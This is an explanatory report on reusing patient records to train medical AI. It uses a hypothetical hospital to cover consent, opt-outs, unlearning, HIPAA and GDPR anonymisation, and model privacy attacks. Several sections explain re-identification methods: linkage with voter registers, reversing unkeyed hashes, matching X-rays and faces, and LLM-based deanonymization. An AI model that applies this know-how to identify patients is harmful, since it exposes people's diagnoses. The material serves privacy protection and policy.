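Others take the same facts as a reason to ask patients again. Northmere could ask when someone proposes the cost-ranking model for insurers, because its purpose is clear by then. For therapy transcripts, Larrauri and colleagues want an opt-in to training that is separate from consent to treatment and explains which data a company will use and derive, for what product, and under what commercial arrangement. Many digital therapy platforms rely instead on terms of service that few users read, and someone whose employer provides the platform must accept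 them or go without care. *LLM research on public biosignals data is needed to protect patients* (2026) also recommends opt-in forms for research data that anyone can download. The forms would name large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots and scribes, and warn people that training is practically irreversible.

That irreversibility limits what asking patients again can achieve. Before training, Northmere can leave out everyone who declines, but afterwards it can only retrain the model or abandon the proposed use. Repeated requests also tire people, and *Ethical issues raised by artificial intelligence and big data in population health*, a 2025 review, notes that AI may create too many occasions for consent as well as too few. Larrauri and colleagues confine their proposal to mental health data because of the stigma and because patients are often in distress when they produce the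 data. That limit seems right, since a hospital that wrote to every patient about each new use of lactate readings would soon get very few replies.

David Larson, a radiologist at Stanford University, and his colleagues doubt that secondary use of clinical data should depend on patients' permission. They published their framework in *Radiology* in 2020, and the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), which publishes the journal, explains their reasoning in *Researchers Unveil Framework for Sharing Clinical Data in AI Era*. They argue that a scan is an observation recorded to treat a patient, and that once it has served that purpose, nobody owns it in the traditional sense for any secondary use. It should then be treated as a public good, which patients, hospitals and developers all have a duty to use for the benefit of future patients. Larson adds that today's patients have benefited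 from what medicine learned from earlier ones, so they should not be able to withhold their own data from use for future patients.

On this view, hospitals do not need to ask for individual consent, and patients would not necessarily be able to opt out. Instead, the framework gives duties to everyone who handles the data. Hospitals must remove identifiers and may not sell data or sign exclusive deals. Recipients must identify themselves, never try to re-identify a patient, and report any identifying details they find, such as a name on a necklace in a CT scan. Companies may profit from the algorithms they build, but not from the data themselves.

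In *Clinical Data Sharing for AI*, Borfitz (2020) asked Megan Doerr, a genetic counsellor at the open-science organisation Sage Bionetworks, about the framework. Doerr supports wide sharing but does not believe the framework can provide the privacy it depends on. She argues that "de-identified" means less as people can cross-reference more data, and that scientists should admit they cannot promise anyone privacy. She would therefore require notice and compensate people harmed by misuse. She also asks who would punish offenders once many more users have access. Yet she too opposes opt-outs, because they would make the data more biased, and wants society to consent collectively through legislation.

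The argument from past benefit has another weakness. Earlier patients' records produced knowledge that any doctor could use, whereas a licensed sepsis model is a product, and patients whose hospital cannot afford it get nothing back. Larson's ban on exclusive deals would let rivals build competing models, which may lower the price, but it does not guarantee anyone access. The duty to contribute also puts some patients at more risk than others, since a person can lose a job over a psychiatric history but not over a potassium level.

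Northmere could adopt almost all of Larson's rules for handling data and still offer an opt-out. The loss would depend on how many patients object and which ones.

### What patients want to know about AI in their care

The largest recent surveys concern the use of AI in people's own treatment. *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare* (Yam, Pasquini and Kikuchi, 2026) reports on a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 US adults in June 2026, weighted to represent the country. Of those surveyed, 72% thought it extremely or very important that a provider tell them about using AI. Respondents most wanted to be told when AI was used to read scans or make diagnoses (81% each), but 72% also wanted to know about note-taking and 56% about scheduling. While 63% wanted more control over the use of AI in their care, 21% were comfortable with the control they had. Only 16% believed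 a provider had ever used AI in their care, and 46% were not sure.

Pew did not ask whether people wanted a veto over each use, but a November 2025 poll by the survey company Verasight came closer to that question. University of Michigan's *AI in Healthcare* reports that 54% wanted to give permission each time before AI helped with a diagnosis or choice of treatment, 32% wanted only notice, and 14% wanted neither. For note-taking, 46% wanted to give permission. The sample for the clinical question was 1,000, according to Verasight's *Many Americans want permission before AI is used in their healthcare*. The Michigan team concludes that opt-outs may not satisfy patients. But ticking "each time" in a poll takes little effort, and a patient whom the sepsis model scores every hour would have to give permission 24 times a day.

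People who have thought about the subject longer seem to care more about being informed than about being able to refuse. In *Patient expectations for artificial intelligence transparency and agency* (2026), members of US hospitals' patient councils rated the statement that all patients should be informed about AI at 4.48 out of 5, and the need for an opt-out at 3.33. The study included only 21 people, nearly all white and well educated. Heart patients in *Patient information needs for transparent and trustworthy cardiovascular artificial intelligence* (2025) ranged from seeing no need for consent to wanting it every time. They were more concerned when third parties might receive their data than when their own care team used it.

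### What patients want when others train on their records

The evidence on using patient data to train AI comes from smaller and less representative groups. Rinderknecht, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Perspectives of Black, Latinx, Indigenous, and Asian Communities on Health Data Use*, surveyed 199 US adults, about half of them Black and over a quarter Asian. While 64.3% were comfortable with developers using their medical information to build AI tools, 91% wanted to be notified and 83.4% thought they should be paid. The team recruited through an academic medical centre and a research database, which probably overrepresents people who trust medicine. Only four respondents were Indigenous and nine were Latino, so the survey provides almost no evidence about either group.

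Kuo, O'Hanlon and colleagues (2026), in *Public perceptions of health data sharing for artificial intelligence research*, studied how such opinions form. In mid-2024 they held eight 90-minute online focus groups with 41 people from across the UK and gave each group three scenarios. Participants were most comfortable with a university cancer study that needed limited, specified data. They were more ambivalent about a general research database, with consent requested during a mental health appointment. They were most cautious about a parent consenting on a child's behalf to a project that involved commercial partners and sending data abroad. The scenarios differed in several ways, so the study cannot show how much of the caution was due to the commercial partners alone.

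In the discussions, one participant said of companies that "illness is money for them", but many accepted commercial involvement if patients benefited and strict safeguards applied. Some felt that researchers should have a defined purpose before taking data, while others suspected that the value of a large collection might only emerge later. Participants did not want to be asked for consent during a distressing consultation. They suggested a cooling-off period, a way to withdraw, and separate choices about companies and sensitive conditions. Of the 41 participants, 30 had a chronic illness and 25 had a degree. The study excluded people without internet access or fluent English.

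In Heseltine-Carp and colleagues' online survey about the stroke project, 60 of 61 people thought it appropriate to use NHS data this way, and everyone in the interviews and focus groups accepted the opt-out. Most of the 83 participants had experience of stroke, personally or through family and friends, and they had read an explanation by the project's own team. They were also judging a single medical purpose, the case Kuo's groups liked best. A few still did not want insurers, technology firms or drug companies to have the data.

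*The Impact of Trust and the Role of the Opt-Out Mechanism* (2025) reports a German telephone survey of about 1,000 people on sharing electronic records for research in general. It found that 43.4% were willing and 22.6% were opposed, leaving about a third without a settled view. Germany shares the records of anyone who does not object, so most of that third would have their records shared by default. An opt-in system would exclude most of them, which would be just as arbitrary.

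A single yes-or-no choice for the whole hospital would therefore fit these opinions badly. Northmere could let patients opt out of its own sepsis model and ask for their explicit consent before a company trains on recorded consultations. The consent form could name the company and state what it expects to gain.

### Consent bias

Consent bias is the distortion that arises when people who consent differ from those who do not. Suppose 10% of Northmere's 100,000 patients opt out, but 25% of the 8,000 patients in one minority group do.

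| | All patients | Patients in the group | Group's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before anyone chooses | 100,000 | 8,000 | 8% |
| After opt-outs of 10% overall and 25% in the group | 90,000 | 6,000 | 6.7% |
| With an opt-in that 20% accept overall and 10% in the group | 20,000 | 800 | 4% |

The opt-out reduces the group's share by a sixth. Analysts can correct for this by counting each remaining member 1.2 times in training, and *LLM research on public biosignals data* argues for similar reasons that worries about selection bias are often overstated. The correction works if the 6,000 who stayed resemble the 2,000 who left. If those who left were mostly people with HIV or a psychiatric diagnosis, the model would still learn too little about sepsis in such patients, and giving the others extra weight would not help.

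de Man, Wieland-Jorna and colleagues (2023), in *Opt-In and Opt-Out Consent Procedures*, reviewed 15 studies of real consent requests for reusing health records. Across the opt-in studies, an average of 84% agreed, so opt-in need not mean a tiny sample. But an Australian study that tried both procedures on parents, in order to link children's vaccination and hospital records, got 21% under opt-in and 95.6% under opt-out. Few of the parents missing from the opt-in group can have objected strongly, given that only 4.4% of the others opted out. Most had probably just not replied. People who agreed under opt-in were also more likely to be men and to have more education and higher incomes.

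In England, the opt-out rate is lower but rising. *The challenge of opt-outs from NHS data* reports a rate of 2.39% in December 2017, under the scheme that preceded the national data opt-out. By July 2025 it was 5.6% (6.2% for women and 4.9% for men), according to *Rapid Access Macular Screening and Evaluation*, which describes a London eye-scan dataset that excludes everyone who has opted out. The rate was about 7.0% in the area that supplied the scans.

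*NHS national data opt-outs* (2024) links a rise in opt-outs among younger adults in mid-2021 to a plan for collecting GP records centrally. Up to May 2021, a large GP research database that excludes people who opt out closely matched the UK population by age, sex, deprivation and ethnicity. Earlier data had shown more opt-outs among Black people than among white or Asian people, but the researchers could not check whether this had changed because ethnicity data were no longer available. A gap like the one in the table could therefore open unnoticed. Northmere should count its own opt-outs by group before each training run. It should also look for clinics with unusual totals, since a few English GP practices seem to have opted out patients by default.

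### What withdrawal can undo

In both US and EU law, withdrawing consent generally affects future use and does not make earlier use unlawful. Its practical effect depends on how widely the data have already been shared.

Northmere can delete a patient's row from the research store as long as someone holds the key that links her to it. It must also find every copy of the row, including those that partners hold. UK Biobank offers its volunteers three levels of withdrawal: no further contact, no further access to their health records, or no further use of anything they gave. Even the last cannot reverse completed research.

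Deleting the row also keeps her out of the next training run, if the analysts rebuild the training set from the current store instead of reusing an old file. The model already in service does not change, and the only dependable way to remove her record's influence is to retrain the model from scratch without it. For a sepsis model with a few dozen weights, this might take minutes, although staff would have to repeat the local validation. For a large language model, it can cost millions. Developers can reduce the cost by dividing the records into, say, ten parts, training a separate model on each, and combining the predictions. A withdrawal then requires retraining only one of the ten models, though the combined predictions are usually somewhat less accurate.

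Machine unlearning is meant to avoid retraining altogether by adjusting the finished model until it behaves as if the withdrawn records had never been in the training set. The crudest method, gradient ascent, shifts the weights in the direction that increases the error on those records. Better methods also train on the remaining records to keep the model useful.

Sharma, Chunchu and colleagues (2026), in *REMEDI*, tested four methods for removing the influence of withdrawn patients' records from models that predict ten common diagnoses from intensive-care records. They compared each result with a model retrained without those patients. In one test, they removed 128 of about 30,000 records, half of which resembled records that stayed. On a scale from 0 to 1, the retrained model scored 0.58 for accuracy on new patients. Gradient ascent badly damaged the model, which scored 0.06, while SCRUB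 produced a score of 0.62. With one of the two models tested, SCRUB was the only method that stayed close to retraining as the deletions grew to 5% of the data.

Sharma and colleagues rate SCRUB the best of the four, but their results give little evidence that it forgot the withdrawn records. On those records, the original model scored 0.64, the retrained model 0.60, and SCRUB 0.65. Their privacy test tries to tell from a model's errors whether a record was in the training set. It scored only 0.04 on the original model, where 0 means pure guessing, so a low score after unlearning is weak evidence of forgetting.

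*AMNESIA* (Davoudi, Iranmanesh and colleagues, 2026) tested four methods of making a language model forget patients. The model had learned 8,820 published patient notes well enough to answer questions about them, and each method was used to remove between 5% and 25% of the patients, chosen at random. Two methods left the model useful but removed almost nothing. Another made it forget, but reduced its answers to repeated words. The fourth kept the model working for smaller requests but ruined it once a fifth of the patients had to be removed. Even at 5%, the model's answers contained as many of the withdrawn patients' medical terms as they did with the two methods that removed almost nothing. New questions could also draw out details that the model no longer gave in reply to the old ones.

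The methods were better at forgetting many people with the same disease, but this did more damage to the model. As the share of patients withdrawn, all with cancer, rose from 5% to 25%, the usefulness score for the remaining cancer patients fell from about 0.83 to 0.37 under the two gentler methods. Patients with other diseases were hardly affected. Many withdrawals after a scandal at one cancer clinic could therefore make a model worse for cancer patients who had not withdrawn. Davoudi and colleagues warn that a hospital relying on any of these methods to honour a deletion request would falsely believe it had complied. Their model is far smaller than those inside commercial scribes, and other methods may do better, but a vendor that promises to "unlearn" a patient should have to show how its model compares with a retrained one.

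Northmere can keep a narrower promise that a withdrawal after training starts will take effect at the next retraining. Its consent form can state this and give the dates of both the training and the retraining.

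## Can patient records be made anonymous?

Many of the duties described so far no longer apply if nobody can tell whose records are being shared, and Northmere could then share them without asking patients or offering them a way to withdraw. How close a hospital can get to anonymity depends on the kind of record and on what else the recipient knows. Anonymity is realistic for a short table of blood results and much harder to achieve for letters and scans.

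### HIPAA's two methods

To make patient records anonymous, a hospital in Ohio must use one of two methods, Safe Harbor or Expert Determination, which HHS explains in guidance from 2012. Both leave a very small risk of identification, which HHS acknowledges.

Safe Harbor is a checklist. Northmere removes 18 kinds of identifier, whether they belong to the patient or to her relatives, employers or household.

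| Group | What Northmere removes |
|---|---|
| Names and contact details | Names, telephone numbers, fax numbers, email addresses |
| Places | Anything smaller than a state, except the first three digits of a ZIP code if more than 20,000 people live in that area |
| Dates | Everything except the year; ages over 89 become "90 or older" |
| Personal numbers | Social Security, medical record, health plan, account, and certificate or licence numbers |
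| Objects | Vehicle identifiers, device identifiers |
| Online traces | Web addresses, IP addresses |
| The body | Biometrics such as fingerprints and voice prints; full-face photographs and comparable images |
| Anything else | Any other unique number, characteristic or code |

Parts of identifiers, such as a patient's initials or the last four digits of her Social Security number, must also be removed. The names of doctors and nurses may stay.

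Northmere must also have no "actual knowledge", which HHS defines as clear and direct knowledge, that the remaining data could identify someone. It would fail this condition if a record gave a patient's occupation as former president of the state university, or described a multiple birth that newspapers had covered. It would also fail if it gave the data to an employee who would recognise his wife's unusual series of operations, or to a company that had said it could identify the patients. Knowing that researchers have re-identified records elsewhere does not count as actual knowledge. A hospital that knows about the studies described below could therefore release data that might be open to the same attacks and still comply with Safe Harbor.

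The method also deprives the sepsis project of useful information, because the date of every blood test must be removed. The analysts can count hours from admission instead, since the rule covers dates rather than intervals, but they can no longer tell the season of each test and so cannot see the winter rise in pneumonia.

Expert Determination lets Northmere keep more detail if a suitably experienced person concludes that the risk of identification is very small. The work usually goes like this:

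1. The expert establishes who will receive the data and which features they could match with a source that contains names. A birth date is risky because it never changes and appears in public registers. A blood glucose result varies from day to day and rarely leaves the hospital with a name attached.
2. The expert recommends changes. Analysts can delete risky values (suppression), make them coarser (generalisation), or replace them with nearby false ones (perturbation), for example by moving each age up or down by as much as two years.
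3. The hospital's data managers decide which of these changes they can accept, and the expert makes them.
4. The expert measures the risk again, repeats the process if it is still too high, and documents the methods and results, which HHS may ask to see.

HHS does not set a number for "very small" risk or require the expert to have a particular degree. The risk can depend on where the data is shared. HHS notes that voter registers were free in North Carolina but cost over $15,000 in Wisconsin, so the same data could carry more risk in North Carolina. Determinations do not expire under the rule, but some experts put an end date on their certificates because computing power and public data change.

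Northmere may keep a code that traces each row back to the patient, as long as it does not derive the code from her details or reveal how the code works. Running her record number through a standard scrambling function, called a hash, does not meet this condition. If the hash uses no secret key, anyone could scramble every possible record number and look for the match.

### Finding a patient by linkage

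Suppose Northmere released these six invented rows after removing only the names.

| Row | Age | Sex | ZIP code | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34 | F | 44021 | Sepsis |
| 2 | 37 | F | 44023 | HIV |
| 3 | 38 | F | 44028 | Asthma |
| 4 | 62 | M | 44051 | Lung cancer |
| 5 | 66 | M | 44054 | Lung cancer |
| 6 | 69 | M | 44057 | Lung cancer |

Someone with the voter register sees that Anna Reyes is the only 37-year-old woman in ZIP code 44023. Only row 2 fits her, so they can tell that she has HIV. HHS describes three conditions for this kind of linkage. The row must be distinctive, another source must attach names to the same features, and the attacker must have a way to compare the two.

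HHS cites estimates that the combination of date of birth, sex and five-digit ZIP code is unique for over half of US residents. The combination of year of birth, sex and three-digit ZIP code, which is roughly what Safe Harbor leaves in a record, is unique for about 0.04%, or some 136,000 of 340 million people.

A table is k-anonymous if every row shares its linkable features with at least k − 1 other rows. The table above has k = 1, because every row is unique. Northmere can raise k to 3 by using ten-year age bands and dropping the last digit of the ZIP code.

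| Rows | Age | Sex | ZIP code | Diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 30–39 | F | 4402* | Sepsis, HIV, asthma |
| 4–6 | 60–69 | M | 4405* | Lung cancer, lung cancer, lung cancer |

Three rows in the table now match Reyes's entry in the register, and nothing shows which is hers. The table does not protect the men, however. A neighbour who knows that Paul Green, 66, was a patient cannot tell which of three rows is his, but can still learn his diagnosis because all three list lung cancer.

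A colleague who is sure that Reyes has never had asthma or sepsis can infer from the women's rows that she has HIV. A second release can also reveal her diagnosis. If another clinic that treats Reyes publishes its own 3-anonymous table, and the diagnoses for women like her are HIV, diabetes and a fracture, only HIV appears in both tables. HHS therefore expects experts to check that nobody can combine one release with another.

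Statisticians have devised stricter conditions, such as l-diversity, which requires a variety of diagnoses within each group. These conditions do little to protect the sepsis data, because each patient's week of hourly heart rates and lactate results is unique, and making three patients share the same readings would ruin the data for training. Those patients are protected because hardly anyone outside the hospital has another copy of the readings with names on it.

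### What attackers have managed

In 1997 Latanya Sweeney, then a graduate student at MIT, bought the voter register of Cambridge, Massachusetts, for $20 and compared it with hospital data on state employees to find Governor William Weld's record. Six voters shared his birth date, three of them were men, and only one lived in his ZIP code. Sweeney later estimated from the 1990 census that date of birth, sex and ZIP code uniquely identify 87% of Americans; Philippe Golle's 2006 estimate, from the 2000 census, was 63%. Daniel Barth-Jones, an epidemiologist, objected in 2012 that the register listed only about half of Cambridge's residents, so it could have omitted another man with Weld's birth date and ZIP code. Weld's collapse at a public ceremony had also been in the news, which made his record unusually easy to confirm.

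Data that meet HIPAA's Safe Harbor standard have been harder to re-identify. In a test commissioned by HHS, researchers compared about 15,000 Safe Harbor records with a commercial database and correctly identified two people. News reports have yielded higher match rates. Yoo, Thaler and colleagues (2018), in *Risks to Patient Privacy*, searched statewide hospital data for patients who had appeared in newspaper stories. They found a unique match for 28.3% of the stories in Maine and 34% in Vermont. When they reduced the data to Safe Harbor's level of detail, the rates fell to 3.2% and 10.6%, which still leaves some risk for patients whose accidents are reported in the local paper.

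Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2019), in *Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets*, used a sample to model how likely a person's combination of features is to be unique in the whole population. They calculated that 15 demographic attributes would be enough to correctly identify 99.98% of Americans in any dataset. This challenges a common argument for data sharing, that a match in a partial dataset might be the wrong person. However, an attacker would have to know all 15 attributes beforehand, which is plausible for a data broker but much less so for a neighbour.

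Since then, language models have automated much of this work. Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Memorization*, gave models the posts of 520 Reddit users and asked them to infer details such as location, income and sex. GPT-4's first guess was right about 85% of the time. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Paleka and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that matches whole identities. It extracts identifying clues from a person's posts, searches for similar profiles, and reasons about the best candidates. The tests included linking accounts on the forum Hacker News to LinkedIn profiles and matching two halves of one person's Reddit history. At best, the system found 68% of the true matches, with 90% of its proposed matches correct, while the best method without a language model found almost none.

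Those were online posts, which differ from a doctor's discharge summary. The closest evidence on medical notes comes from Jiang and colleagues (2026), who argue in *Paradox of De-identification* that Safe Harbor was designed for tables. They trained a model on notes with the listed identifiers removed, and it could predict a patient's neighbourhood from the diagnoses alone. This doesn't name the patient, but it narrows the search. Patients who have written about their own illness online are probably the most exposed, because an automated system can now compare a de-identified letter with thousands of forum posts, which few people would have bothered to do by hand.

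### Letters and notes

Identifiers must be removed wherever they appear, and HHS treats a column headed "name" the same as a sentence that names the patient's daughter. Hospitals cannot check millions of notes by hand, so they use software. The software's recall is the share of identifiers it finds, and its precision is the share of its removals that were identifiers. Low precision damages the data, for example by deleting "Parkinson" from "Parkinson's disease".

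Dernoncourt, Lee and colleagues (2017) trained a neural network to remove identifiers from patient records. Norgeot, Muenzen and colleagues (2020) built Philter, which does this by combining rules, word lists and statistical analysis of language. Altalla' and colleagues (2025) instructed GPT-4 to remove the identifiers. Wiest, Leßmann and colleagues (2025) instructed Llama 3, which a hospital can run on its own computers, so that no letter has to leave the hospital.

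| Tool | Notes used in the test | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network, 2017 | i2b2 2014, a shared set of 1,304 US notes | 97.38% |
| Neural network, 2017 | Intensive-care notes from a Boston hospital | 99.25% |
| Philter, 2020 | i2b2 2014 | 99.92% |
| Philter, 2020 | Notes from the University of California, San Francisco | 99.46% |
| GPT-4, 2025 | Notes from a cancer centre in Jordan | 83.18% |
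| Llama 3 (70B), 2025 | 250 German clinical letters | 99.24% of identifying characters |

The figures can't be used to rank the tools, because the studies counted identifiers differently and used different notes. GPT-4 is also several generations old, and current models may do much better. The rows for Philter are more useful to Northmere. Philter missed 0.54% of identifiers in one hospital's notes, nearly seven times the 0.08% it missed in a shared test set. A vendor's recall figure is therefore a poor guide to how well a tool would work on Northmere's own letters.

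Even a tool with 99% recall leaves many identifiers in a large set of records. A million notes with five identifiers each contain 5 million identifiers, and the tool would miss 50,000 of them. If the misses are random, each note has a 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 4.9%, chance of still containing at least one identifier, so roughly 49,000 notes would be released with identifiers in them. At GPT-4's recall of 83.18%, the tool would miss about 840,000 identifiers.

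Some of these are harmless, such as a ward's telephone extension, but others are surnames. *In the Name of Fairness* (Xiao, Lim and colleagues, 2023) tested nine de-identification methods and found significant differences in how well they caught names associated with different groups. Northmere could therefore meet its overall target while protecting some patients less well than others.

One remedy is to replace the identifiers the software finds with realistic false ones instead of blacking them out. A reader who sees "Mrs Okafor" then can't tell whether the name is invented or one the software missed. Carrell and colleagues described this method in 2013 as "hiding in plain sight". It gives little protection when a missed name appears with a rare disease and a home town.

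### Scans and recordings

A scan contains identifying details in its file header, in any text printed on the picture, and in the picture itself. Software can empty the header and cover the text, but the developer needs the image of the body, so that has to stay.

Packhäuser and colleagues (2022) trained a neural network to judge whether two chest X-rays showed the same person, using a public collection of 112,120 images from 30,805 patients. It was right 95.55% of the time. When they used an X-ray to search for others of the same patient, the top result was correct in more than 99% of cases. An attacker can identify a patient this way only with a named X-ray of that person, which a previous clinic, an employer or an insurer might have. The attacker can then read every diagnosis attached to the patient's images in the public set.

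Head scans also show the face. Schwarz and colleagues (2019) photographed 84 volunteers, rebuilt their faces from MRI scans, and compared the two using ordinary face-recognition software. The software ranked the right photograph first for 70 of the volunteers (83%). Rocher and colleagues (2025) showed that accuracy on a small group can fall sharply as the number of candidates grows, so picking one person out of a city's population would be far harder. But a family member or colleague trying to identify a scan has only a few candidates to consider. Software that removes or blurs the face lowers the success rate, though not to zero, and may spoil the scan for studies of the eyes, jaw or sinuses.

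The ambient scribe's recordings raise the same problem. Voice prints are on the Safe Harbor list, so Northmere could not credibly treat the original audio as de-identified, even after cutting out every name. Transcripts are easier to de-identify, though they contain more stray remarks about relatives and work than an ordinary clinical note.

### The European test and the same data in two hands

The GDPR has no list of identifiers. Under its recital 26, data are personal if the organisation or someone else could identify the patient by means they are reasonably likely to use, given the cost, time and available technology. The Court of Justice of the EU, in *European Data Protection Supervisor v Single Resolution Board* (2025), repeated its earlier view that the risk of identification is insignificant if the law prohibits identification or if identifying the person would take disproportionate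 time, money and labour.

That judgment of 4 September 2025 concerned coded data sent to a recipient without the key. The Single Resolution Board, the EU body that deals with failing banks, had invited shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular to comment on its compensation decision. It passed 1,104 comments to the consultancy Deloitte, each with a random code that only the board could trace to a person. Several people complained that the board had not told them Deloitte would receive their comments. The EU's data protection supervisor argued that pseudonymised data remain personal for everyone as long as the key exists.

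The Court of Justice of the EU disagreed. The comments were still personal data for the board, which had the key, but they might not be for Deloitte if it could neither undo the coding nor identify the authors in other ways, such as by comparing the comments with other information. The case arose under the data protection law for the EU's own institutions, which the court interprets in line with the GDPR. A single file of coded sepsis records from Lyon could therefore be personal data for one organisation that holds it but not for another.

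| Holder | What it could compare the file with | Are the records personal data? |
|---|---|---|
| Northmere | The key | Yes |
| A software developer | Nothing with names | Possibly not |
| A health insurer | Named claims with admission dates | Yes |

If the developer passes the file to the insurer, the records count as personal for that transfer and for whatever the insurer does with them. Northmere must also tell patients that a developer will receive their coded records, even if the developer never holds personal data. According to the court's press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), this duty applies when an organisation collects the data and depends on whether that organisation can identify people.

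Data can also stop being anonymous without being altered, because the test takes account of the technology available when an organisation processes them. If nobody could affordably identify the patients in a file in 2020, the file might still be personal data in 2026 if a language model can identify them cheaply. A contractual ban on identification helps the developer argue that the data are anonymous, but the court referred to identification prohibited by law, and a contract is a weaker obstacle.

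EU governments have decided not to change the definition of personal data. The European Commission had proposed that data would not necessarily be personal just because someone could use them to identify an individual. Data protection authorities replied that a definition "should say what personal data is, instead of what it is not", according to the privacy professionals' association IAPP. They also objected to letting the Commission decide when pseudonymised data stop being personal. A Council of the EU note from earlier in 2026 dropped both ideas, with the support of most governments, and proposed a separate article on pseudonymisation. In September, *EU governments revise GDPR pseudonymized data rules in new digital package compromise* (Tar, 2026) reported a draft rule on coded data much like the Article 25a described earlier.

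That rule is close to what the court had already decided, so enacting it would make the law easier to find but change little for Northmere. Keeping the definition intact seems better for patients, since the Commission's version would have loosened it for every kind of data to settle a question about coded records.

UK courts may take account of the EU ruling but do not have to follow it. For a hospital in Leeds, the Information Commissioner's Office recommends a practical version of the test in its 2025 guidance, which is whether a "motivated intruder" could identify someone from the records. The intruder is a reasonably competent person with access to the internet, libraries and public records but no specialist hacking skills. This test is useful in all three countries because a hospital can carry it out by giving a few capable people a sample of the records and two weeks to try to identify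 patients. In 2026 they should also have a good language model.

### The I-MED inquiry

Between April 2020 and January 2022, I-MED, Australia's largest radiology network, sent just under 30 million imaging studies and a similar number of reports to Annalise.ai, an AI developer it had set up as a joint venture with Harrison.ai. I-MED neither told the patients nor asked for their consent. After press coverage in September 2024, Australia's privacy regulator, the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), made inquiries and published the results in July 2025.

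I-MED argued that it needed neither consent nor notice because the data were no longer personal information. Before sending them to Annalise.ai, it had separated the data from its main records and scanned them with text-recognition software. It hashed names, addresses, phone numbers and patient numbers, and shifted dates randomly within a set number of years. It grouped unusual values into large cohorts and blacked out any text in or near the edges of the images. The contract forbade Annalise.ai to make patients identifiable or to pass the data on, and required it to store them securely and report any personal information that arrived by mistake.

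Annalise.ai reported a very small number of such mistakes, and the two companies deleted or de-identified the material. The OAIC examined samples and found nothing identifiable. It concluded that the remaining risk was low enough for the data to fall outside the Privacy Act, and closed the inquiries without further action. It called the case an example of good privacy practice but added that this was not an endorsement and that it could still open an investigation.

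The decision is encouraging for hospitals, but it is a limited test of anonymity. The OAIC's report doesn't give the number of errors or the size of the samples, and it mentions no attempt to re-identify anyone by matching scans. Finding errors also depended partly on Annalise.ai's staff happening to notice them. The hashing method also matters because HHS would treat a patient number hashed without a secret key as an identifier. Shifted dates would not satisfy Safe Harbor, so an American hospital copying I-MED's approach would probably need an expert's determination.

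The scans' anonymity depended in large part on the contract. According to I-MED Radiology's *Update on recent reports regarding Harrison.ai*, Harrison.ai now owns Annalise.ai outright, so the recipient is no longer a company that I-MED partly controls. In the EU, I-MED would probably have had to tell patients about the sharing even if the scans were anonymous to Annalise.ai.

### What a policy should require

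Northmere's policy should require anyone who labels a dataset "anonymised" to say how it was done. The register entry for each release should name the method, the person who applied it and the intended recipient. For the sepsis table, the entry might record an expert determination, made for one university, that covers hourly readings with no dates. If a company asks for the same table a year later, the entry does not cover the new release, because the company may hold other data that could identify patients.

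The entry should also give an error rate that staff have measured on Northmere's own records. For notes, two people read a random sample that the software has cleaned and count the identifiers it missed. As a rule of thumb, if they find no misses among n identifiers, the true miss rate is probably below 3/n. Checking 300 identifiers therefore supports a claim of 99% recall at best. To claim 99.9%, they would have to check 3,000, or about 600 notes at five identifiers each. They should sample every clinic and compare results across groups of names. For tables and scans, the entry should instead report an attempt to re-identify patients, with how many staff tried to identify and how many they succeeded in identifying.

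A re-test date matters because the anonymisation method may weaken over time even if the data do not change. Testing once a year seems reasonable, with an earlier test if the recipient changes, if Northmere adds new records to an old release, or if a new public dataset overlaps with its patients. Northmere cannot recall data it has already released, so the results mainly affect the next release. However, the contract can require the recipient to delete the old copy if a re-test fails. If the recipient has trained a model on that copy, the hospital must also consider what the model may have retained.

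Finally, the policy should ban re-identification, including attempts to match the data with other sources, and require anyone who recognises a patient by accident to report it and tell no one else. It should exempt the hospital's own testers and any doctor who has to contact a patient about a dangerous finding. In the UK, re-identifying de-identified personal data without the consent of the organisation responsible is already a criminal offence, subject to some defences. HIPAA does not bind most software companies that receive de-identified records, so in Ohio the contract may be the only thing that stops a company from trying to re-identify patients.

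## Can a trained model reveal the patients it learned from, and what prevents it?

A trained model can sometimes reveal the patients it learned from. The risk depends on the model's size, how its developers trained it, and what an outsider already knows about the patient. Northmere's sepsis model has a few dozen weights, far too few to store anyone's chart. The language model inside the scribe has billions, enough to store whole paragraphs of clinic letters if the vendor trains on them.

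### How a model gives patients away

A model that has memorised a discharge letter may repeat part of it when a user types the opening words, even if the user only wants help with a similar letter. In a membership inference attack, someone who already holds a person's details uses the model to work out whether that person's record was in the training data. In a reconstruction attack, the attacker recovers parts of a record that they did not have.

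| | What the outsider needs | What they learn | Harm to the patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised text in an output | Access to the model, and often the opening of the real note | Names, dates or phrases from the note | Exposure, possibly to a user who was not looking for it |
| Membership inference | Much of the person's record, and usually the model's confidence scores | That the person was in the training data | Serious if everyone in the data had the same stigmatised condition |
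| Reconstruction | Part of the record, or the changes to the weights during training | Diagnoses or readings they did not have | Disclosure of a secret, such as an addiction |

Membership inference works because a model is often more confident about records it was trained on. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026) recounts how Shokri and colleagues used this in an attack in 2017. They trained imitation models on data they controlled, so they knew which records each model had been trained on, and then trained a classifier to recognise the difference in confidence. The attack works best against an overfitted model, one that does much better on its training patients than on new ones. Small hospital datasets make overfitting more likely.

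Researchers disagree about how much membership inference threatens privacy. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (2026) argues that an inference threatens privacy only if it is unequivocal, that membership inference rarely is, and that attacks on large, well-trained models barely beat guessing. Suppose an HIV clinic trains a model on 1,000 of a city's 100,000 residents, and an attack flags half of those patients but also 5% of everyone else. It flags 500 patients and 4,950 other people, so a flagged resident has about a 9% chance of being a patient. That is weak evidence, but it is about nine times the 1% chance before the attack, and a prejudiced employer may act on it.

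The same attack on Northmere's sepsis model would reveal only that someone had once been an inpatient.

### What tests on medical models have found

Lehman and colleagues (2021) trained BERT, an early language model from Google, on intensive-care notes containing invented patient names, then tried to make it connect names with conditions. Simple probes recovered nothing meaningful. A year later, Mireshghallah and colleagues applied a stronger membership test to models trained on medical notes, comparing how well the target model and a reference model predicted the same text. The test had a 0.90 chance of ranking a training record above one the model never saw, compared with 0.66 for earlier tests. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect test would score 1.

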